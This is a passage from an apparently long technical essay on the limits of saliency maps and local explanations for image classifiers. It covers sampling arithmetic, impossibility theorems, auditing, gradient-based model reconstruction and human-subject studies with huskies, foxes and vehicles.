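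Unclear coverage affected people's judgement in a study with 26 students. In one task, they predicted how a model would answer questions about a photograph, and could choose "I don't know". The explanations concerned the words of the question, not regions of the photograph:

| Explanation | Questions they felt able to predict | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 61.5% |
| One from LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% |
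| One anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% |

LIME made the students much more willing to predict without making them more accurate. The results varied, though. After seeing two explanations of a model that predicts income, students with LIME were right 89.9% of the time and students with anchors 87.4%.

Anchors lose much of their advantage for photographs. The software keeps some regions of the picture and pastes another image over the rest. A network still classified parts of a beagle as "beagle" with more than 90% confidence when they appeared underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body, so it evidently didn't need legs or a plausible setting. But the anchor's condition is that these exact regions of this photograph are visible, and no other photograph of a beagle satisfies it. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that their image perturbations can't be used to compare explanations across images. To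 turn an image anchor into a general rule, someone therefore still has to guess which property of the regions carries over to other photographs.

Coverage also matters to outsiders who want to check a company's explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) shows that the number of queries these outsiders need depends heavily on how local the explanations are. This is one of several formal limits on what such explanations can reveal.

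### How many maps would be enough?

If a network has a second strategy that acts in a share p of images, the probability that n randomly chosen maps all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a strategy that acts in 5% of images, ten maps miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Share of images where the strategy acts | Chance that ten maps all miss it | Maps needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
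|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The formula also works in reverse. If the maps for eight randomly chosen images all show the same strategy, the model could still use a different one on up to 31% of images, at the usual 95% confidence level.

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the images are drawn independently and at random from those the model will face in use. Ten frames from one video aren't ten independent draws, and a hospital's archive may contain nothing from next year's scanner. The calculation also assumes that the map shows the second strategy whenever the model uses it and that the viewer recognises it, although a single strange map among 299 is easy to dismiss as noise. If both happen in only half of those cases, the viewer needs 598 maps instead of 299.

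More maps don't solve the tag problem either. If every available horse image has the tag in the lower left corner, 299 maps will fit the same five rules that eight maps do. Random sampling can reveal a strategy that looks different in the maps, but it can't separate features that always occur together in the collection.

Zhou and colleagues used several procedures to derive rules about their sentence-sentiment model's attributions from 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences, then checked the rules on 1,910 others. With ten sentences, only one combination of rule and procedure was correct more than 80% of the time, and its rule concerned very common words such as "the". Rules that started from a belief about how the model ought to behave did poorly overall, which suggests that someone who already expects a network to look at the animal may also infer an unreliable rule.

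### Hand-picked and correctly classified examples

The maps in papers and presentations are rarely a random sample. According to *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps* (2024), many studies rely on a limited subset of heatmaps accompanied by the researchers' own explanations. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that visual inspection can lead to unintentional cherry-picking, and compares it to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe. An engineer who leaves a few "messy" maps off a slide may be removing the only evidence that the model uses a second strategy.

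Readers can't easily detect selective reporting afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied explanations that describe how an input would have to change for the output to change. It found that selective reporting can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even to an auditor who knows a lot about the procedure. It recommends deciding in advance how to generate and report explanations. The same advice seems sensible for saliency maps, where discarding an inconvenient example is just as easy.

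Choosing varied examples doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues used an algorithm to pick a diverse set of sentences. The resulting rules covered more words in some cases than rules from random sentences, but they were generally less valid because the diverse set under-represented common words.

Many people also look only at images that the model classified correctly. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) examined a small network that distinguishes handwritten fours from nines. From the map of one correctly classified four, it concluded that the network "has learned a semantically meaningful feature detector". But the map of a four that the network mistook for a nine showed little importance at the crossbar, the feature that best separates the two digits. This second map contradicts the general conclusion, even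 though the first may have been accurate.

Some arithmetic shows how much this selection can hide. Suppose a second strategy acts in 5% of images and gives the right answer for half of them, while the main strategy is right 95% of the time. Among correctly classified images, the share where the second strategy acts is:

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 2.7%

Ten random maps of correct classifications would miss the strategy about 76% of the time, up from 60%. The strategy accounts for about 34% of the errors, so ten random maps of errors would miss it less than 2% of the time. Looking at errors can therefore reveal a strategy that often fails using only a few maps, though it greatly exaggerates how common the strategy is. It doesn't help with a shortcut that gives the right answer on every available image, as the tag did for all eight horses.

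## How much can maps provably reveal?

Better sampling removes some of the ambiguity between rules, but several theorems show that attributions alone can leave opposite behaviours equally possible. Another theorem seems to conflict with these by showing that a modest number of gradients can reveal an entire network. The theorems rest on different assumptions about what the reader already knows about the model and whether the reader can choose the inputs.

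### One attribution, two opposite behaviours

Suppose a model's only input is the brightness of a patch, which is currently 2 on some scale. Someone wants to know whether a slightly brighter patch would get a higher score. The model could be either of these:

f(x) = x/2

g(x) = 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x

The functions f and g both equal 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 2. The slope of f is 0.5 everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives the patch an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The slope of g is 2 for the first half of the path and −1 for the second, which also averages 0.5, so the patch gets the same attribution even though f rises near the input and g falls.

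An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. Let h(x) be 1 − x/2 up to x = 1 and x/2 after that. It matches f for x ≥ 1, so it is just as sensitive to the patch. But h is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so the patch's attribution is 0.

A baseline closer to the input, such as 1.5, gives f and g attributions with the right signs, 0.25 and −0.5. However, that baseline would also fail for a function that changes direction between 1.5 and 2.

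Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a general theorem, which appeared in a journal in 2024. They treat a person reading attributions as someone carrying out a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be "the score rises with this feature" and the alternative "the score falls". The reader looks at the attributions and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis, perhaps with the help of a coin. Two numbers describe how well this works:

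- Specificity is the probability that the reader keeps the null hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the reader rejects it when the alternative is true.

Both are worst-case numbers. If a reader is right about a thousand rising models and always wrong about one, the specificity is 0.

A reader who sees an attribution of 1 for both f and g has to reject the null hypothesis with the same probability in both cases. If that probability is 0.7, specificity is at most 0.3 and sensitivity at most 0.7. The theorem states that for any such test:

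specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the map and rejects the null hypothesis 70% of the time will be right 70% of the time when the hypothesis is false and 30% of the time when it is true. These two rates add up to exactly 1, so reading the map is not guaranteed to work better than guessing.

The theorem applies to every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. If a model applies either f or g to one pixel and ignores the rest, a complete and linear method gives that pixel an attribution of 1 in both cases.

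The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range the reader is asking about. A black pixel with a black baseline doesn't meet this condition, but Integrated Gradients gives that pixel 0 whatever the model does. Second, for any behaviour near the input that the reader wants to test, the set of possible models must include some that behave that way there and follow two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't, and for them the attributions do reveal the behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result from single features to groups, so it also applies to questions about a whole region.

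*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), an earlier paper with a weaker result, shows that eight methods, including gradients, occlusion, LIME and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function over some neighbourhood. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, that paper proves that an attribution fails to match the model in some neighbourhood, whereas their own result covers the neighbourhood the reader is asking about.

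### Matching any number of gradient maps

A gradient map does distinguish f from g, since their slopes at 2 are 0.5 and −1. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change to the input. But the map doesn't show how small the change must be, and collecting maps for more images doesn't solve this in principle.

Suppose someone has inspected n images, x₁ to xₙ, and knows the model's score S and its exact gradient for each one. Write ‖x − x₁‖² for the squared distance between two images, which is the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. Now multiply the squared distances to all the inspected images:

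p(x) = ‖x − x₁‖² × ‖x − x₂‖² × … × ‖x − xₙ‖²

This product is 0 at every inspected image and positive everywhere else. Its gradient is also 0 at every inspected image, because a squared distance is flat at its lowest point. The model S(x) + c × p(x) therefore has the same outputs and gradient maps as S on all n images, for any number c. If c isn't 0, its score differs from S's on every other image.

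For example, suppose someone inspects f(x) = x/2 at x = 0 and x = 2. Subtracting p(x) = x²(x − 2)² from f(x) leaves the values at those inputs (0 and 1) and the slope at both (0.5) unchanged. But at x = 1 the new function gives −0.5 instead of 0.5, and at x = 3 it gives −7.5 instead of 1.5.

The product p can become very large, but p/(1 + p) has the same zeros and flat points and always stays below 1. Adding a large multiple of this fraction to a "wolf" score would produce a classifier that behaves normally on the inspected photographs but labels almost every other photograph "wolf".

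The construction also works for Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SmoothGrad. These methods compute each map from a finite number of altered copies of the image, so we add those copies to the list of inspected images. For Integrated Gradients, we replace the distance to the image with the distance to the nearest point on the line from the baseline to the image. Grad-CAM and LRP need a separate argument, because their maps also depend on how the network implements the function.

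Whoever builds the altered model has to know in advance which images will be inspected. If the model is built first and someone then draws photographs at random, a few of them will be enough to reveal a classifier that answers "wolf" almost every time. The construction shows that maps don't determine a model's behaviour on other images without a further assumption about the model or the sample. This doesn't make maps worthless, any more than it makes test accuracy worthless, since the construction also preserves the model's outputs on the inspected images.

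### When does an explanation narrow the possibilities?

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) investigated which assumptions about a model are enough for explanations of it to be informative. They later retitled the paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which suits it better because it has both positive and negative results.

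The analysis starts with the set of functions that the model could be, given what the reader already knows. The model's output for one input rules out every function that gives a different output there. The explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have received a different explanation. An explanation that rules out no remaining functions is called trivial. Examples are an edge detector's picture and an explanation that just repeats the model's score.

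A reader who can rule out a few functions may still have learned nothing useful. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set of remaining functions, which measures how well the set can fit random labels. Each of n random inputs is labeled +1 or −1 by a coin flip. The function that best matches these labels is the one with the highest average of label times output over the n inputs. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of this highest average over the random inputs and coin flips.

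A set with a single function has a complexity of 0, because the coin-flip labels are as likely to disagree with it as to agree. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the set can match any labels, the complexity is 1. Suppose the set contains only two functions, one that always gives 1 and one that always gives −1. With two inputs, the labels are equal half the time, for a score of 1, and different half the time, for a score of 0, so the complexity is 0.5. If an explanation rules out one of the functions, the complexity falls to 0.

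These are some of their results. Several involve decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about single features.

| Explanation | What the reader already knows about the model | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | It is linear | Yes |
| Gradient | It is linear apart from tiny wiggles | No |
| Gradient | It is differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1 | No |
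| Gradient | Its slopes are limited | No |
| Gradient | Its slopes and its curvature are limited | Yes |
| Gradient with a guarantee of local stability | Its slopes are limited | Yes |
| SHAP | It is a decision tree of any depth | No |
| SHAP | It is a decision tree of limited depth | Yes, if n is large enough |
| Anchor with a precision below 1 | It is a decision tree of any depth | No |
| Anchor with a precision of exactly 1 | It is a decision tree of any depth | Yes |

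The negative results for gradients use an idea similar to the product of distances. Any function that fits the coin-flip labels can be bent in a tiny neighbourhood of the explained input until its gradient there matches the model's. It still fits the labels, so the explanation hasn't reduced the set's ability to fit such labels. Günther and colleagues note that their negative results extend to any number of explanations if each one is uninformative.

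The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP uses outputs far from the explained input. But apart from an average over all inputs, it uses only outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can fit the labels in small areas that share no values with the explained input, without changing its SHAP values. Günther and colleagues suspect that Integrated Gradients may behave differently from plain gradients because its path crosses a larger area, but they don't analyse this.

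A curvature limit of β means the slope can change by at most β per unit of distance. If the slope in some direction is 1 and β is 2, the slope is still at least 0.5 after moving 0.25 in that direction, and the score has risen by at least 0.1875. The altered "wolf" classifier would violate any modest limit. Suppose two inspected photographs differ by 0.3 in each of their 150,528 numbers, so their squared distance is about 13,500. Near each photograph, the slope of c × p/(1 + p) then changes by about 27,000 × c per unit of distance.

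Alternatively, a developer could guarantee that the explanation is locally stable by stating a radius within which the gradient changes by no more than a given amount per unit of distance. This guarantee would specify part of the explanation's coverage.

Neither condition helps the reader much in inferring a general rule. The two photographs above are about 116 units apart, so a guarantee with a radius of 1 around the first doesn't cover the second. With only a curvature limit of β, the slope at the first photograph determines the sign of the slope at the second only if β is less than about 1/116 of the slope at the first. A classifier that smooth would be nearly linear between the two photographs. An informative explanation can therefore describe the effect of slight changes to one photograph of a wolf without showing how the classifier would respond to changes in the next.

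Günther and colleagues wrote with tabular data in mind, such as rows listing people's age and income. Their mathematics covers any list of numbers, including the pixels of an image, but they leave the consequences for images to future work. They also don't measure how informative an explanation is, so even the smallest fall in complexity counts as informative. They note that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a useful limit on curvature may be achievable, but this work doesn't show how low that limit would have to be.

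### Auditing explanations from outside

A developer who doubts an explanation can test the model on inputs close to the original, but a patient or campaign group usually can't. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied an auditor who gets a random sample of inputs, with the model's outputs and explanations for them, and wants to check that the provider hasn't invented the explanations.

One way to audit explanations is to treat each one as a region around an input, paired with a simple classifier that should agree with the model inside that region. For a gradient, the region is a small ball and the classifier is linear. The local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the classifier and the model disagree. The auditor tries to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above a chosen threshold. If a region contained only the input itself, the loss would be zero, but the explanation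 would add nothing to the model's output.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other sampled inputs that fall in its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of samples needed grows as the regions become less likely to contain a random input. In high dimensions, that number quickly becomes impractically large. If inputs are spread evenly and a region covers half the range of each feature, it contains one input in 1,024 with 10 features and about one in a million with 20. These fractions don't apply directly to real photographs, which aren't spread evenly, but a small ball around one photograph of a husky is still unlikely to contain any other photograph in the sample.

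The theorem covers two-class classifiers, and it leaves out SHAP because a SHAP explanation has no clear region. Passing the audit also wouldn't prove that an explanation is honest, since it could fit the model locally and still mislead in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't audit explanations in this way, and that a third party would need more access to the model. An auditor who could choose inputs inside each region wouldn't have to rely on chance to get them.

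### Recovering a network from chosen gradients

Someone who can choose the inputs and gets exact gradients can learn much more. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) worried that companies would reveal their secret models by explaining them. For a linear model, one gradient is enough, because the gradient is the list of weights.

They then proved a result for networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units:

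f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ × max(0, Aᵢ · x)

Here Aᵢ is the list of input weights of unit i, Aᵢ · x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and wᵢ is the unit's output weight. A unit that is switched on adds wᵢAᵢ to the gradient, and a unit that is switched off adds nothing. The gradient therefore stays the same until a unit switches. The algorithm exploits this:

1. Pick a random line through the space of inputs and compare the gradients at points along it.
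2. When two points have different gradients, keep halving the gap between them until only one unit switches within it. The difference between the gradients is then wᵢAᵢ, except that its sign may be wrong.
3. Repeat this for each of the h units.
4. Use the outputs at 2h chosen points to work out the signs.

Suppose a network with two inputs computes 3 × max(0, x₁) − 2 × max(0, x₂). Its gradient is (3, 0) at the input (1, −0.01) and (3, −2) at (1, 0.01). The difference, (0, −2), gives the weights of the second unit.

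The number of queries grows roughly as h log h and doesn't depend on the number of pixels, because each gradient contains a value for every pixel. The reconstructed network gives the same output as the original for every image. The proof assumes that no unit's input weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights. Milli and colleagues left open whether the proof extends to deeper networks.

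This is compatible with the impossibility results because the reader knows that the model has one hidden layer of h units. Adding a multiple of p(x) would produce a function that no such network computes, so the reader could rule it out. The reader also chooses artificial inputs on either side of each switch, while a person looking at maps usually has a fixed set of photographs.

Milli and colleagues also trained copies to reproduce the observed gradients, a simpler approach that works for any architecture. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that a copy of a convolutional network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label-only queries. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries roughly tenfold, at a lower target accuracy.

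These experiments show that gradients contain a lot of information, but much of it is lost in a displayed heatmap. The attack needs the gradients' signs and magnitudes, which are removed by taking absolute values and rescaling. An accurate copy may also have learned a different rule from the original, just as the tag and the horse shape were equally good cues for the eight horses. Even a perfect copy still has to be interpreted, though its owner can experiment on it freely.

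### Trained networks and the worst case

Nobody trains a network to be g, or to answer "wolf" for everything except ten chosen photographs, so training on real images may produce only models whose maps are a good guide to their behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't exclude this, but they offer two kinds of evidence against it.

The first is a calculation of how often the attribution at x = 1 and the slope there have opposite signs in a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. The answer is between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the attribution is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs then differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

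The published condition on the baseline is too weak for this result. A single baseline input of 0.9 satisfies it, but the signs then differ less than 1% of the time. The published range holds if the baseline inputs average 0. So opposite signs can be common even in simple models, but how common depends heavily on the baseline.

The second kind of evidence comes from trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular data sets and three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. For images, they sampled 10 pixels and changed one at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked whether they could tell from the attributions if the output rises more when the pixel gets brighter or darker, and if changing the pixel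 alters the output unusually strongly.

On images, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to random guessing. On tabular data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were still close to guessing in most cases, but the other three sometimes did much better. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks for tabular data may be simpler, so a local slope gives more information about them.

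This result counts against the objection, but maps of trained networks may still be informative about regions. People ask whether a network uses the snow, not one pixel of it, and one pixel usually has very little effect. The results were similar for changes as small as 1% of the range, and below that the computed output sometimes didn't change at all. The image version of SHAP also hid groups of pixels instead of calculating a value for each one. Maps do better on removal tests, which work on regions, and Grad-CAM beat random rankings in the breast MRI study.

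Smilkov and colleagues found sharp swings in slope, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't guarantee the smoothness that would make gradients reliable. Networks with planted triggers resemble the altered "wolf" classifier, so training can produce this kind of model. But somebody has to plant the trigger deliberately, so these networks aren't evidence that it often happens by accident.

Training also doesn't determine which of several equally useful features a model will rely on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint mostly about tabular data, argue that if two features are closely correlated, no ranking that places one above the other can be both faithful to each model and stable across retraining. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Two correlated columns in a table resemble the tag and the horse, but neighbouring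 pixels are correlated in more complicated ways, so the percentage can't be applied to images.

So the objection is right that the theorems don't predict how often a person will be wrong about an ordinary trained network. They do show that even when a rule inferred from maps is correct, part of its support comes from something other than the maps, such as a limit on curvature, knowledge of the architecture or a representative sample. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it.

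## Do people learn a model's behaviour from its maps?

People who look at saliency maps also know something about wolves, snow and cameras, so they may infer correct rules that the maps alone can't prove. To test this most directly, researchers have people study a model's outputs on some images, with or without maps, and then predict its outputs on new images. In other experiments, researchers ask people to name the feature a model relies on, or to say whether they would trust the model. The results depend heavily on which question people are asked and which feature the model uses.

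### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained their wolf classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed its predictions for ten other photographs to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

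Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue.

The experiment had no control group that saw the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, and hearing the same question again may have suggested that they had missed something. The photographs were also strong evidence even without maps, because snow matched the classifier's output in all ten. The students didn't have to predict anything, although most who named snow could presumably have predicted the label for another husky in snow.

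### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, a method for measuring how much a model relies on a concept, includes a less encouraging experiment. The researchers wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them. The caption always named the object in one network's training data and was always a random word in another's. To find out what the networks used, the researchers tested them on photographs without captions. All four could still recognise cabs, so the researchers concluded that the picture mattered more than the caption for that class.

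Fifty crowd workers then looked at maps from one of these two networks, made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For each class and method, a worker saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Workers were very confident roughly as often when wrong as when right. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other didn't, so a user would have had to know which method to trust.

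The test without captions doesn't fully establish what the networks used. A network that could recognise a cab from either the picture or the caption would pass it, just as the invented max network recognised a horse with or without the tag. So workers who thought the caption mattered to the network trained on reliable captions may have been partly right. The same explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random captions, because those captions carried no information about the label. Workers still saw no clear difference in importance between the picture and the caption for cabs in that network.

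### Predicting cats and horses

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a 2020 test in which 64 participants with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and falsely detected it in three. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph in question.

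Participants who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer in 14. Maps didn't make people more confident, and showing the network's class scores didn't significantly change their accuracy.

Both results are low. The network labelled 10 of the 14 photographs "cat" or "horse", so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know this and tended to assume the network would be right. They predicted a correct output 67.3% of the time, but the network was correct on 42.9% of the photographs. They did well on the photographs where the network correctly detected the animal and poorly on its mistakes. The paper gives two different pairs of accuracy figures for the mistakes, though all four are below 50%.

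Participants also listed the features they thought the network used. With maps, 83.9% of these were features that a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as its ears, legs or saddle. Without maps, the share was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. The researchers suspect that maps may lead people to neglect contrast or brightness, which have no particular location. The experiment didn't check whether the network relied mainly on features such as legs and ears, in which case the change would have been an improvement.

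The maps were also least informative for animals that the network missed. These photographs contained little evidence for the label, so the maps highlighted little and did not clearly show why the network failed.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

In 2022, Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, reported a much larger set of prediction tests. They collected data from 1,150 crowd workers and, after screening, analysed about 240 for each of three tasks:

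- In the husky and wolf task, the model relied on the background.
- In the leaf task, a model distinguished two plant families whose leaves people can't tell apart by shape.
- In the fox task, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Half of the husky and fox examples showed mistakes by the model, so recognising the animals wasn't enough to predict the labels.

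Each participant saw one kind of map or none. The maps appeared only while people were studying, because a map can reveal the output without showing what the model used. Participants could look back at their examples during the test, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

A control group saw saliency maps in the older vision-science sense, which don't depend on the model. If those maps had helped, it might have been only because people paid more attention to the images.

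Colin and colleagues measured how much a method helped by its utility:

utility = accuracy after studying with maps / accuracy after studying without maps

They then combined the three rounds into a single figure. On huskies and wolves, people without maps scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% in the three rounds. People with Grad-CAM maps scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, for a utility of 1.34. These are the utilities for all the methods:

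| Map shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad produced statistically significant gains on huskies and wolves, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on leaves. No method helped on foxes. The unrelated maps helped little or not at all on any task, so extra attention can't explain the large gains on huskies.

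The leaf result is weaker than its utilities suggest. In the first round, people with plain gradient maps scored 83.2% and people without maps scored 70.1%. By the third round, those scores were 82.4% and 78.6%, and people with unrelated maps scored 80.2%. People could learn from the leaves and the model's outputs alone, so the maps may mostly have helped them learn faster. On huskies, the group without maps never came close to catching up.

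Even the husky result doesn't show that people learned the exact rule. The test photographs were similar to the ones they had studied, so someone who thought the model used snow could score as well as someone who thought it used any pale background.

### Why maps didn't help with foxes

Colin and colleagues tested three possible explanations for the difference between the tasks. One was that the less useful maps were less faithful. They measured faithfulness with the deletion test and found no pattern that could explain the failure on foxes. On the other two tasks, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. Six methods are too few to show that faithfulness makes a map less useful, and deletion scores have their own problems. But the result is a good reason not to treat deletion scores as a substitute for testing people.

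The maps might instead have been too complicated to understand. Colin and colleagues roughly measured each map's complexity by how much JPEG compression could shrink it, since simpler pictures shrink more. The simplest maps were the most useful on huskies, but the fox maps were not significantly more complicated than the maps for the other tasks.

Their preferred explanation is that maps don't show what the model detected in a highlighted region. This matters little if the map highlights snow for one class and grass for the other, but it matters a lot if the map highlights the ears for both kinds of fox.

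To test this, Colin and colleagues used LPIPS, which approximates people's judgements of visual similarity, to compare the regions that each method highlighted in the two classes. The more similar the regions looked, the less useful the maps were. All the fox maps had high similarity scores.

This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. It covers six methods but only three tasks, which differed in many other ways. Colin and colleagues chose the foxes because the network misclassified so many of them, and its mistakes may not follow any rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples. The group without maps also stayed at around 60% throughout. The similarity scores depend on the maps, so an unfaithful map would have led the researchers to compare the wrong regions. A more direct test would be to tell one group which property of the ears mattered and check whether their predictions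 improved.

### Finding a shortcut without a warning

An engineer inspecting a new model usually doesn't know whether it has a shortcut or what the shortcut might be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation by planting a shortcut (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images made the network predict that class more than 85% of the time.

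They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts and didn't warn the others. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model with shortcut, no warning | Model with shortcut, warning |
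|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. People shown SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating of 3, one point lower than people without explanations did, so the maps may have raised some doubts. But a 3 is hardly a rejection, and the warning didn't lower the rating.

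These ratings are an imperfect measure of what people noticed. In the pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Someone in the dog-breed study could have noticed the tag and still given the model a 3.

Adebayo and colleagues also used SSIM to score how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag. For dog photographs with a tag, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 on average for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal networks. For X-rays of hands, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56. SSIM isn't a reliable substitute for human judgement, but these figures suggest that a highlighted tag on a map is poor evidence that the network relies on it.

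The researchers struggled to detect a blurred-background shortcut with these methods, even when they knew what to look for. An engineer who doesn't know about a shortcut, such as a tag, may also have no images that contain it, in which case no map can highlight it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. But even if two models' explanations differ measurably, a person who sees only one of the models may not notice anything wrong.

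### Judging one output at a time

A map might still help someone decide whether to accept a single output, which doesn't require a general rule. Nguyen and colleagues tested maps on image tasks in a large 2021 user study. Adebayo and colleagues report that maps were no more effective in that study than showing people the most similar training images.

Colin and colleagues describe a version of this task in which people see four outputs, each with its explanation, and have to pick the correct one. They object that researchers who simplify some of the explanations can't compare the methods fairly, because complexity is part of what makes an explanation hard to use. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, report that Grad-CAM enabled people to do better than chance in a study by Kim and colleagues, who didn't test the differences between map types statistically.

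People could succeed at this task without learning which image features the model uses. For example, they could learn to distrust scattered maps if those tend to accompany mistakes, but that wouldn't help them predict the model's output for a photograph shown without a map.

### A map designed to give the answer

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether the main problem is the quality of the maps. Alongside SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, they used an "oracle" map, which they drew using simple rules to reveal the right answer or at least point strongly towards it.

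The participants, who all had some experience with machine learning, did two tasks. In one, they compared a network that detected buses and trains with one trained on wrong labels, which detected cars, vans and trucks instead. They chose which was more likely to be right about particular photographs and which to use at a station. In the other, they predicted whether blurring a large rectangle in a photograph would change a network's output.

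For the blurring task, the oracle map highlighted the vehicle when the network had detected a bus or train, and showed random speckle when it hadn't. The intended lesson was that blurring the vehicle could remove a detection, but blurring couldn't create one. Each group studied 32 examples. Some groups saw maps only on those examples, while others also saw them during the test:

| Maps | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
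|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

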